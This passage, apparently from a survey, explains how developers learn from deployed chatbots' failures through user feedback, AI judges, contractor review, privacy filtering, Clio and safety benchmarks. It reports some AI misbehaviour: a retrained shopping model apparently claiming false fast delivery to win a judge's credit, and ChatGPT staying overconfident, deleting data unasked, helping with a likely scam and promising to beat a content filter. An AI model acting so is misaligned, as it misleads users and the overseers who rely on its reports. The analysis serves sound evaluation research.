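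In a second round, the researchers had crowdworkers talk to the improved chatbots, then retrained the best SeeKeR system on the new conversations. Its word overlap with reference replies rose from 19.0 to 19.5 on familiar tasks and from 20.9 to 21.5 on new ones. No human ratings support this gain. The second batch of data was also much larger than the first, so the improvement could come from the amount of data as much as from its freshness.

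Meta then used the feedback to help train BlenderBot 3, a model with 175 billion parameters that it opened to the public in 2022. Crowdworkers rated 64.8% of its replies as good, against 43.0% for OPT-175B, a Meta model of the same size given only a few worked examples in its prompt. BlenderBot 3 had trained on other conversations too, so feedback can't explain the whole difference. But corrections of small models seem to have helped one more than fifty times their size, which limits how far the result about fresh feedback can be relied on. A good search query is probably a useful example for any model, regardless of which one needed the correction.

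Even the best of these models sometimes stated falsehoods and contradicted themselves. Crowdworkers faulted 11.6% of BlenderBot 3's replies for poor use of search results, compared with 10.2% for the best version of SeeKeR.

Some users of a public chatbot also give bad feedback on purpose. Xu and colleagues warned that such users could teach a model misinformation or toxic language. In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju and colleagues, 2022), Meta's researchers looked for ways to identify helpful users and ignore trolls. Even a perfect troll filter would let through mistaken corrections from sincere users.

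### Keeping corrections in a memory

In all these systems, a correction has no effect until the next training run. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) stored corrections in a memory instead of updating the model's weights. Their model, proScript, lists the steps needed for an everyday goal. Its plan for a trip to see an alligator allowed driving to the zoo and getting into the car in either order. A user could respond with a general rule, "Get in a car before driving".

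A second model, the corrector, turns the rule into an edit of the faulty list. The system also stores the rule in memory with that list. When proScript later produces a similar list, the system finds the closest match in memory and passes the rule stored with it to the corrector. The researchers trained the corrector on 843 examples before deployment, and neither model changes after that.

The corrector predicted exactly the expected edit 38% of the time when given the right rule for a list, compared with 3.5% for a version that received no feedback. To test the memory, the researchers made altered copies of 72 cases, for example by replacing a bus with a train. With rules recalled from earlier cases, the system got 16.7% of the edits exactly right, compared with 6.9% without feedback. Even when given the correct rule every time, it got only 22.2% right. All these figures are somewhat too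 low because a correct edit worded differently from the expected one counts as wrong.

Corrections stored in a memory take effect at once, and a developer can delete a bad one, which is much harder after a model has trained on it. But a stored rule helps only when the system recognises a similar case, and bad rules still do harm. When Tandon and colleagues gave the corrector irrelevant feedback, exact matches fell to 3%. They also warned that wrong or malicious feedback could pollute the memory.

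### Learning from edits and purchases

Most people won't explain to a chatbot what it should have said, but programmers fix faulty code suggestions anyway because they need the program to run. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used these corrections in *Echo* at Tencent, whose CodeBuddy assistant suggests code at the cursor. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used CodeBuddy daily, averaging 273 requests each.

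For every request, the system records the code before and after the cursor and tracks what the programmer writes between them. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system takes the code then in the gap as the right answer. This code is often many lines long, so a larger language model trims it to the short piece that would have been useful at the time. Further checks remove broken code, passwords and malicious patterns. The training data also includes some cases where the model should have suggested nothing. The team fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 of these examples to produce the final code directly.

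Programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted 25.7% of the assistant's suggestions at the start and 35.7% five months later. Among users outside the company, the rate was 25.01% for the old model and 37.55% for the new one. These are the developer's own figures. They don't show the effect of repeated rounds of feedback alone, because the team also kept improving its extraction, trimming and filtering throughout the five months. Acceptance can also rise because a model has learned to withhold suggestions that would probably fail. The share of all code that came from the assistant is harder to raise that way, and inside Tencent it grew only from 35.2% to 38.3%.

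Echo learns from successes as well as failures, since a suggestion that the programmer keeps also becomes an example. But the final code is only what the programmer settled for. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a quick hack, and that telling hacks from good solutions will matter more as the model improves.

Purchases are another signal that requires no extra effort from users. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) combined purchases with complaints from the logs of Jingyan, the shopping assistant of the Chinese retailer JD.com. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, in two stages.

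The first stage used reinforcement learning on 6,303 sessions that had ended in a purchase. The model ranked the available products and received a higher reward for placing the product the customer had bought closer to the top.

The second stage used 7,437 replies where the customer's reaction revealed a problem. An AI judge found and sorted these cases. Outright criticism made up only about 8% of the full dataset. In about two thirds of it, customers added a requirement that the assistant could have inferred from the context. For training, the model writes a new reply using only the information available before the customer reacted. The same model is then given the customer's reaction as well, and calculates the probability of each possible next word at every point in that reply. Training shifts the probabilities the model produces without the reaction towards those it produces with it,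 so the model learns to address such problems before a customer raises them.

After both stages, the model ranked the purchased product first in 42.1% of test sessions, up from 26.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from training on the purchases. Its new replies resolved 60% of complaints, up from just over 54%, mostly because of the second stage.

Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on old logs instead of with live customers, and an AI judge decided whether a reply had resolved the complaint. One of their own examples gives reason to doubt the judge. A customer wanted clothes that would arrive the same day, and the original assistant offered sets from several brands that would all arrive the next day. The retrained model recommended two of the same brands and claimed that they came through channels with 30-minute delivery. The judge counted the complaint as resolved, but if these were the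 same products, the claim was probably false and the model got credit only for reassuring the customer.

### When learning from users makes a model worse

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small models that keep learning from their users with nobody checking what they learn. The models, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, are small enough to run on a phone. Each day the model attempts 30 tasks for a simulated user, and each night it trains on the attempts that a judge accepted as successful. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, most lasting between two weeks and a year, and varied the judge.

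Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where a model scores up to 100 points for buying what the user asked for. The 0.6-billion-parameter model started at about 13. When the judge scoring its attempts knew the true outcome, the model reached 62 within a week and stayed near that level. When the model judged its own attempts, it rose to 55 in a week and fell back to 27 by the end of the second week. Letting it read the user's reaction as well did not prevent the decline, and after a year such models averaged 5.

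Kongsilp then handed the judging to a separate model that read the user's reactions and did not change during the run. The second version of this judge failed when users were polite. In one case, the model bought nothing for a simulated shopper, who still left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this reaction the top score, so the model trained on the failed attempt. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three such attempts on the first night, dropped to 3 points or below the next day, and never recovered.

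The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and teaches the model nothing if it isn't. It read 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. Four of five runs reached 53 to 60 points after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after one misread farewell. But the stricter judge also rejected more genuine approval, which left the model with about two lessons a day instead of 20. By day 60 the four surviving runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 points, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. The shortage of lessons may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the cause open because some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer.

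These collapses are much larger than the self-feeding chatbot's loss of about one point in accuracy when Hancock and colleagues left dissatisfied users' messages in its training data. That loss was probably small because the chatbot imitated sentences people had written, even if the classifier had misread the users' mood. Kongsilp's model imitates its own attempts, so it learns to repeat a failure when a user's reaction is misread.

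The task also exaggerates the effect. In WebShop, the model learned little more than to complete a purchase, which it did in 19% of test tasks before training and 99% after two weeks with the true outcome. The products it bought matched the requests no better than before. A few bad lessons can probably undo such a simple habit more easily than a broader skill. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in WebShop.

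Reading users' reactions correctly is not enough if users cannot see the result. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which the outcome depends on a database that the customer cannot see. Customers sincerely thanked the model for cancelling flights that it had not cancelled. As a result, 80% of the lessons came from failed conversations. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 23% of the test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days.

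Even with correct lessons, judged by the true outcome, the same model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. It succeeded most often at airline tasks, so about three quarters of its lessons came from them. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. This is weak evidence because the tests were small and each condition had three runs, but it suggests a risk for any system that trains mainly on its own successes.

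Kongsilp proposes that future work learn from what users do instead of what they say. A shopper may stay polite but give up without buying anything, and a returned item or a second call about the same flight can reveal a failure that the customer missed at first. This evidence may arrive weeks later, when the version that made the mistake is no longer in use.

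## Finding failures in ChatGPT conversations

Kongsilp's small models each had one simulated user, who reacted to every attempt. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users and nobody rates most of their conversations, so OpenAI has to find failures before it can diagnose them. It can wait for users to report failures, use AI judges to search the conversation logs, or pay people to read them.

User reports take the least work to collect. A thumbs-down identifies one answer, and a written complaint may explain what was wrong with it. But reports are scarce. In three months, NVIDIA's assistant received only about one thumbs-down for every 60 employees. The people who press rating buttons may also differ from those who don't, and nobody can report a mistake they haven't noticed. Many users who do notice one type "that's wrong" into the chat instead of pressing a button, which leaves a record that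 a developer can search.

### AI judges that look for unhappy users

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI searches that record. The method has three steps:

1. An AI judge, in this case one of OpenAI's internal reasoning models, reads past conversations and looks for places where the user's mood gets worse. It only reads conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models.
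2. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change. It writes a diagnosis, with quotations from the conversation as evidence and an account of the apparent effect on the user.
3. AI models group similar diagnoses into clusters and summarise each one, so that staff can see which faults recur.

Nobody gives the judge a list of faults to look for. An annoyed user can draw attention to any kind of failure, while a conventional filter for, say, bad medical advice can find only the kind its designers thought of.

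In one case, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently gave a place and a magnitude from out-of-date sources, but the user meant a much more powerful earthquake somewhere else. The user questioned the answer several times, and each time ChatGPT stood by it and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. The judge noticed that the user's account contradicted ChatGPT's, that the cited sources were wrong, and that ChatGPT was far too confident given this evidence. ChatGPT had never expressed doubt or asked when and where the user had felt the shaking.

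Another user asked for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. It was unclear whether the macro should clear cells in particular columns or remove whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and wrote code that deleted them without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The user ran it, lost all their data, and came back surprised and annoyed. The judge faulted ChatGPT for neither asking what the user meant nor choosing a version that did no permanent damage.

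Both diagnoses depended on what the user wrote afterwards. The first answer about the earthquake had a place, a magnitude and sources, and the macro was one reasonable reading of the request, so a judge that saw only the question and the answer might have passed both. The self-feeding chatbot's classifier relied on the same kind of evidence. A judge that reads the whole conversation can also find patterns. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, when it could have done the next step. One such question is harmless, but by the end the user had told it to stop.

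### How much the search finds

Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. Searching these conversations is therefore more efficient than reading at random, but it can still miss most violations.

For example, suppose the user's mood gets worse in 5% of a million conversations, and 4% of those conversations contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. A team that reads 10,000 conversations at random will find about 210 violations, and a team that reads 10,000 in which the mood got worse will find about 400. But the 50,000 conversations in which the mood got worse contain only 2,000 violations, while the other 950,000 contain 19,000. Even a team that read all 50,000 and missed nothing would therefore find less than a tenth of the total.

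Sheahan reports the ratio but not the two rates behind it, and doesn't explain who decided whether a conversation contained a violation. If the AI judges did, an angry user could have influenced their decisions as well as the search.

A separate test compared judges of different strength. OpenAI assembled a set of conversations from production traffic and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Human experts labelled the severity of the problem in each conversation, and the judges scored it from 0 (nothing wrong) to 7 (most severe). GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts', followed by those of o3 and then o1, two earlier OpenAI reasoning models. The judges ranked in the same order on F1, a measure of how well they detected failures. The stronger judges did better mainly because they caught more failures. Letting a judge think for longer also improved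 its severity scores, but less than using a stronger model did. Sheahan concludes that o1, only about a year old at the time, was not capable enough for this work.

The test set contained a larger share of bad behaviour than real traffic does, which makes a judge's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half the conversations in a test are failures. If only 2% of real conversations are failures, about 27% are correct, and staff who follow up the alarms will mostly be reading good conversations. Clustering helps because a fault that appears in hundreds of separate diagnoses is less likely to be a false alarm, although a judge can make the same mistake hundreds of times.

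As a further check, OpenAI compared the clusters for three of its models. The judges found fewer untrue statements in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, but more problems of tone, because GPT-5 was less colloquial. They found GPT-5.1 more honest and correct than GPT-5, and better at following instructions. These differences matched OpenAI's internal tests and posts on social media, so the judges respond to real changes in behaviour. This agreement is weaker evidence that they can find faults nobody knew about. The individual cases are more convincing evidence of that, since few people would have thought to write a test for that earthquake question in advance.

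### Why OpenAI does not train on mood

OpenAI uses sentiment to decide which conversations to examine more closely. Sheahan states that sentiment is not a goal for the model or a target for optimisation, although OpenAI could in principle use the same measurements as a reward signal.

A model could easily earn such a reward in the wrong way. In the earthquake conversation, ChatGPT could have calmed the user by agreeing with their belief about the location, whether or not it was true. JD.com's shopping assistant may have done something similar when it promised 30-minute delivery.

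A user may also be in a bad mood for reasons that aren't the model's fault, or because they want something the model shouldn't provide. One user in Sheahan's study asked ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly desperate messages asking another person for money, including a request for a gift card. The judge attributed the distress in the messages to the user and flagged the conversation. It then identified a resemblance to a romance scam, and found that ChatGPT had first advised against asking for money and then helped anyway. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The flag was useful for finding a failure, but a reward based on mood would have penalised ChatGPT for distress that its answers hadn't caused. Another user was frustrated because ChatGPT had guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter, and the filter blocked them. The judge flagged the false guarantee. Rewarding a model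 for the user's mood could have taught it to evade filters better.

Errors also have different consequences in search and training. When a drop in mood turns out to mean nothing, a search has led someone to read one conversation unnecessarily, while training has pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction. Training on mood would also make the search less effective. If the model learned to keep people cheerful whatever it told them, their mood would drop less often without any fall in the number of failures.

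### When the user is content with a bad answer

This search misses failures that users don't notice, as when the parent thanks a chatbot for the wrong dose of fever syrup, or when the simulated airline customers thanked Kongsilp's model for cancellations it had never made. It also misses people who get a poor answer and leave without replying, because the judge needs at least one later message to see a change.

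Sheahan reports that the judges identified some problems that the users seem not to have noticed, but the search still started from conversations in which something had upset the user. To find failures in conversations where the user was content, a developer has to sample conversations regardless of mood and check the answers against something other than the user's reaction, such as a medical reference, a booking database or an expert's knowledge. Even a modest random sample would give an estimate of how many failures the mood-based search misses.

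### Project Lily

OpenAI also pays people to read conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, found that hundreds of contractors were reading and rating ChatGPT's replies under that codename. They could see whole conversations, but not usernames. The investigation was based on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI* describes how contractors score ChatGPT's answers. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt and sums up in one sentence what the user wanted. The contractor then compares four answers from ChatGPT and notes at least three points on which they follow or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants. The contractor scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and explains the choice in writing.

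According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, contractors check whether an answer addresses the question, but much of their review concerns how it is written. They mark down flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis and stock AI phrasing. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it may not claim experience it hasn't had, for example by starting a sentence with "as a chef". Contractors flag obvious factual errors but do not otherwise check whether an answer is true. Tom's Hardware infers that OpenAI probably has other teams for that.

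The guidelines do call for extra care with medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources, so a contractor might mark down the answer about the fever syrup. But 15 ml is a plausible dose for a child's medicine, and a contractor who doesn't know the syrup's strength would see no obvious error. Human reviewers who mainly judge style can miss the same confidently stated mistakes that users miss.

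One contractor, who earned more than $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and said that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other. These changes also affect the data. If the rule on emojis changes between two batches, a rating of 5 may not mean the same thing in both, and a model trained on both will learn a mixture of the two rules.

### How close the scoring is to RLHF

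The work closely resembles that of InstructGPT's labellers, who also gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 in addition to ranking it. Project Lily's scores convert easily into the comparisons needed to train a reward model. For example, if four answers score 6, 4, 4 and 2, they yield five comparisons, because one of the six pairs is a tie.

The scores and written reasons also preserve information that comparisons leave out. If a contractor scores four answers 2, 2, 1 and 1, the scores show that even the best answers were poor. Someone who reads the reasons could then change the guidelines or write new example answers.

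If OpenAI uses the scores to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, Project Lily's contractors are supplying RLHF data on prompts from production traffic. If it only uses the scores to compare versions of ChatGPT or to select answers for supervised fine-tuning, the project isn't RLHF. A user ordinarily sees one answer, so at least three of the four were probably generated for the exercise, and a low score for one of those reflects a failure that no user saw.

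### What the privacy filter removes

Before a conversation reaches a contractor, a small language model called Privacy Filter is supposed to remove personal information. OpenAI (2025) described it as a tool for masking such information in training data, and later released a version that anyone can run. The filter labels every token of a text in one pass instead of writing new text. It looks for eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It replaces each item it finds with the name of its category.

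On a public benchmark, the released version found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked was personal. OpenAI uses a version with further fine-tuning for its own work, so the figures for Project Lily may differ. In its announcement, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too much or too little from short texts, and that it is "not an anonymization tool".

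That last warning matters because people can recognise someone without a name or a number. Suppose a woman writes that she is the only midwife on a small island and that her doctor has just diagnosed her with epilepsy. Neither detail clearly belongs to any of the eight categories, but anyone from the island would know who she was. Contractors on Project Lily also saw a summary of the user's memories from earlier conversations, which could include interests and sometimes a location. The summary helps a contractor judge whether an answer suits the user, but it also brings together details the user had mentioned separately.

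IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* adds that users in some of the conversations had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that the filter can miss unusual identifying details and content that is personal only in context, particularly in shorter conversations.

Masking also makes diagnosis harder. In OpenAI's demonstration, the filter removes a product's launch date from a work email. If a user asked ChatGPT how many days were left until the launch, a contractor reading the masked version could not tell whether the answer was right.

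### OpenAI's reply

404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats to improve the model. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but afterwards it pointed to a help page, which states that people may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, but where few users were likely to see it. Elsewhere on its website, it discussed human review mainly in connection with safety and rule-breaking. One person who worked with the prompts told 404 Media that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

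*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites EDPS v SRB, a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that an organisation's duty to inform people arises when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. On that reading, the filter does not excuse OpenAI from telling users. The judgment does not settle whether an old help page is enough to meet the duty.

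Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI two days after the report. Their proposed class action alleges that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that third-party companies review millions of chats without consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). No court has yet tested these claims.

### Whose conversations developers may use

A developer's policies limit which conversations an AI judge or a contractor can read. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* compares these policies at the main companies. The table combines that comparison with the companies' published terms.

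| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting for consumers | "Improve the model for everyone", on by default | "Help improve our AI models", which users choose when they sign up or accept new terms | "Keep Activity", on by default for adults |
| Not used for training by default | Enterprise, Business and Edu accounts; data from the API; Temporary Chats | Business, government and education products; data from the API; Incognito Chats | Workspace accounts for organisations; Temporary Chats |
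| Possible review with the setting off | Checks for abuse | Conversations that safety systems flag | Some review to protect users and systems |
| Retention | Deleted chats go within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already removed the link to the user or must keep them for legal or security reasons | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise usually 30 days after deletion | Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed, even if the user deletes them |

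ChatGPT Plus and Pro, like the free version, allow a person's chats to be used for training by default. Users can switch this setting off, but IBTimes Australia reports that conversations from before the change remain eligible for review.

Anthropic's rule for consumers was stricter until August 2025. It did not train on their conversations with Claude unless the user had submitted feedback or a safety system had flagged them. That month, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, it asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. For those who agreed, it extended retention from 30 days to five years. The new terms applied to new conversations and to old ones that the user resumed. Existing users had to accept or decline by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude.

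IBTimes Australia calls the resulting system opt-in, while Clubic treats it as a setting that users have to turn off. Both are partly right, because Anthropic asked users to choose but had already set the switch to "on" in the window where it asked. Some people will have accepted without reading it, so the number who agreed is a poor measure of how many wanted to take part.

Courts can also change how long chats are kept. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) describes how a preservation order of May 13, 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright case interrupted that practice. OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended that September.

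### How the exclusions skew the sample

These rules protect people and also determine which failures a developer can find. OpenAI trained InstructGPT largely on prompts from people who used its API. It now leaves data from the API and from large organisations' accounts out of training by default, so its sample of production traffic comes mostly from consumers.

Company staff may ask a language model about a 90-page contract or an internal program with thousands of files, and a consumer sample contains few requests like these. As an invented example, suppose a fault affects 1% of consumer conversations and 5% of company conversations, and companies account for 30% of all conversations. The true rate is then 2.2%, but a developer that samples only consumer conversations will estimate 1% and may rank the fault well below others that matter less. Collecting ten times as many consumer conversations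 would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 2.2%.

Users of the consumer products can choose what to withhold. Someone with an embarrassing symptom or a legal problem has more reason than most to open a Temporary Chat or switch off training. If many people do this, the sample will contain fewer conversations on the subjects where a bad answer can do the most harm. If users have opted out, OpenAI may still train on the conversations they rate but not on the rest, so the data includes this group only when they felt strongly enough to give a rating.

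Developers have other ways to learn about the missing conversations. A company that uses a model can run its own deployment feedback loop, as NVIDIA did, and report what it finds. Developers can also hire specialists to write realistic legal or medical tasks. But both methods depend on someone knowing what to look for, and the search for unhappy users was meant to avoid that.

### Clio

Anthropic developed another way to study conversations, in which analysts see only summaries of large groups. Tamkin and colleagues describe the system, called Clio, in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024). It works in stages:

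1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts a few facts about it, such as what the user wanted to do and in which language. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Clio turns each summary of the topic into a list of numbers, arranged so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
3. Claude writes a title and a description for every group. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a further check removes descriptions that could identify someone.
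4. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad subject such as programming to a narrow one such as fixing errors in a particular tool.

To test Clio, the researchers generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. They then applied it to a million real conversations with Claude. Building web and mobile apps was the most common use, at more than 10% of conversations.

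Clio can help developers find failures, especially in their safety filters. Anthropic compared Clio's groups with the conversations its filters had flagged, and found that the filters sometimes missed harmful requests when the user asked for a translation. The filters also wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who were planning a fight. Clio also grouped together conversations from a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had no reason to object.

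Clio's privacy protections limit what it can find. It discards small groups of conversations, so it would miss a single disastrous spreadsheet macro that OpenAI's judges could flag. Clio also starts by summarising what people are trying to do, and a summary such as "asks for the dose of a children's medicine" is the same whether Claude's answer was right or wrong. Anthropic can learn from a group of such conversations that many parents ask about doses, so the subject deserves a test. To write one, the team still needs specific questions, either from users who have allowed Anthropic to read them or from someone who can invent realistic ones.

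## Turning failures into tests for the next model

A failure example can improve a later version of a model even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer has 300 recorded questions about medicines that its current model got wrong. It can test two candidate versions on them and release the one that answers more correctly. It can also hold back a candidate that does worse than the current model, or identify which kind of question still gets wrong answers and work on that next. In each case, the examples affect the new model only through people's decisions. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) from earlier rounds of testing before releasing it in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

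OpenAI also builds tests from production traffic. Some use conversations that earlier models handled badly, some use conversations in which a user reported a factual error, and some use an ordinary sample of what people ask.

### Production Benchmarks

The Production Benchmarks are evaluation sets of difficult conversations, sorted by the kind of content OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI introduced them because recent models passed nearly everything in its older tests, so the scores no longer told the models apart. It built the new sets around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. The score is the share of a new model's answers that don't break the policy. OpenAI runs the test without the filters that surround the model in ChatGPT, so the score describes the model alone. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* extended the sets to mental health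 and emotional reliance. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

The table gives some of the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), as percentages. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Model | Help with violent crime | Self-harm | Gore | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 80.0 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 96.1 | 87.7 | 94.8 |
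| GPT-5.4 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 83.1 | 96.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4 | 94.5 | 70.8 | 97.3 |

The scores do not rise steadily from one version to the next. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 similar to its predecessors except on gore, where the two smaller models scored only about 60%. It released them anyway and pointed to extra protections in ChatGPT that limit gore for users it believes are under 18. A developer can therefore respond to a bad score by relying on a filter instead of retraining the model.

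Small differences between test results may be due to chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares two versions of a faster model with a test that counts only the conversations where one version passed and the other failed. If each version passed 20 conversations that the other failed, there is no evidence of a change. The drop from 85.7% to 80.6% on sexual content was statistically significant, but the larger drop from 90.4% to 82.7% on hate was not, presumably because the hate test set is smaller.

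A low score can also come from a fault in the test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model scored 86.8% on hate, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Training the model until the score recovered would have taught it to refuse legitimate translations. For Astra, OpenAI plotted safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests, which would make such a mistake easier to spot.

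### Conversations that users flagged as wrong

Another test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. OpenAI removes identifying details, has the new model answer, and checks the claims it makes. On this test, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says the two improvements differ because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

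An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 4% of the old model's claims are wrong, each response contains 20 claims, and errors occur independently. The chance that all 20 are right is $0.96^{20}$, or 44.2%, so 55.8% of responses contain at least one error. The new model's error rate per claim is 23% lower, at 3.08%, but it makes 25 claims per response. The chance that all 25 are right is $0.9692^{25}$, or 45.7%, so 54.3% of responses contain at least one error, about 3% fewer than before.

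The example treats "23% more likely to be correct" as "23% fewer wrong claims". If OpenAI's wording is literal, GPT-5.4 was right at most 81% of the time, because 1.23 times any higher figure exceeds 100%. That is possible on questions chosen for their difficulty, but it seems more likely that OpenAI meant 23% fewer wrong claims.

The error rate per response is closer to what users care about. A parent who reads 24 correct facts about fever and one wrong dose still has the wrong dose. But a model can lower that rate just by saying less, and it can improve its accuracy per claim by padding answers with safe facts, so a developer needs both figures to notice either change.

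OpenAI extended the test in later system cards. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it added a set of prompts from conversations that depend heavily on facts and another of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An AI judge with web access looked for errors. The model did better than its predecessor on all three sets, especially on the medical, legal and financial questions.

Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also reported whether a model repeats the specific error the user flagged. A model that avoids the old mistake but makes a new one does well on this measure and badly on the overall error rate. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and again repeated flagged ones significantly less often.

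### What hard cases cannot measure

A collection of hard cases cannot show how often a model fails in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns against using the scores that way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) shows how misleading that would be. On the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.4 gave a forbidden answer to 21% of the harassment prompts and 6.7% of the sexual ones. In ChatGPT, the rates were 63 per 100,000 answers for harassment and 110 per 100,000 for sexual content. The benchmark rate was therefore about 330 times the real one for harassment and about 60 times for sexual content. No single correction would fix both, and the benchmark wrongly ranked harassment failures as more common than sexual ones.

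Tests built from an old model's failures can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the two models each fail at random on 2% of prompts. A developer runs the old model on 100,000 prompts and collects the 2,000 it got wrong. The new model fails on about 40 of these, so failures appear to have fallen by 98% although the new model is no better. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Anything picked for an unusually bad result tends to do better next time because part of the bad result was chance.

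The old model would also fail on only about 40 of the 2,000 if it answered them again. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh answers from both models and cannot use the recorded failures as the old model's score. This applies especially to the measure of repeated errors, since the old model might not repeat a flagged mistake either.

Fresh answers don't remove all of the new model's advantage, because models also have lasting weaknesses. If the old model always gets leap years wrong and the new one always gets time zones wrong, a set built from the old model's failures will contain many leap years and few time zones. The new model will score better even if its own weakness does just as much harm. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in a test against fixed jailbreaks, where GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra. It says this was expected because automated attackers had written the prompts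 to defeat earlier models.

A drop in score on such a set is therefore more informative than a rise. GPT-5.6's score on the gore cases dropped, even though the selection should have helped it if most of those cases came from older models.

### Deployment Simulation

To estimate how often a new model will fail, a developer needs conversations that nobody chose for their difficulty. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, replays a random sample of recent conversations with the new model. The technique behind it is resampling, which keeps the start of a recorded conversation and has a different model write the next answer. Williams and colleagues divide the process into five steps:

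1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the AI judge that detects each kind, and count. The share of answers with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
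5. After release, run the same judges on real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

The fifth step makes the forecasts unusual among safety tests, because real use can prove them wrong.

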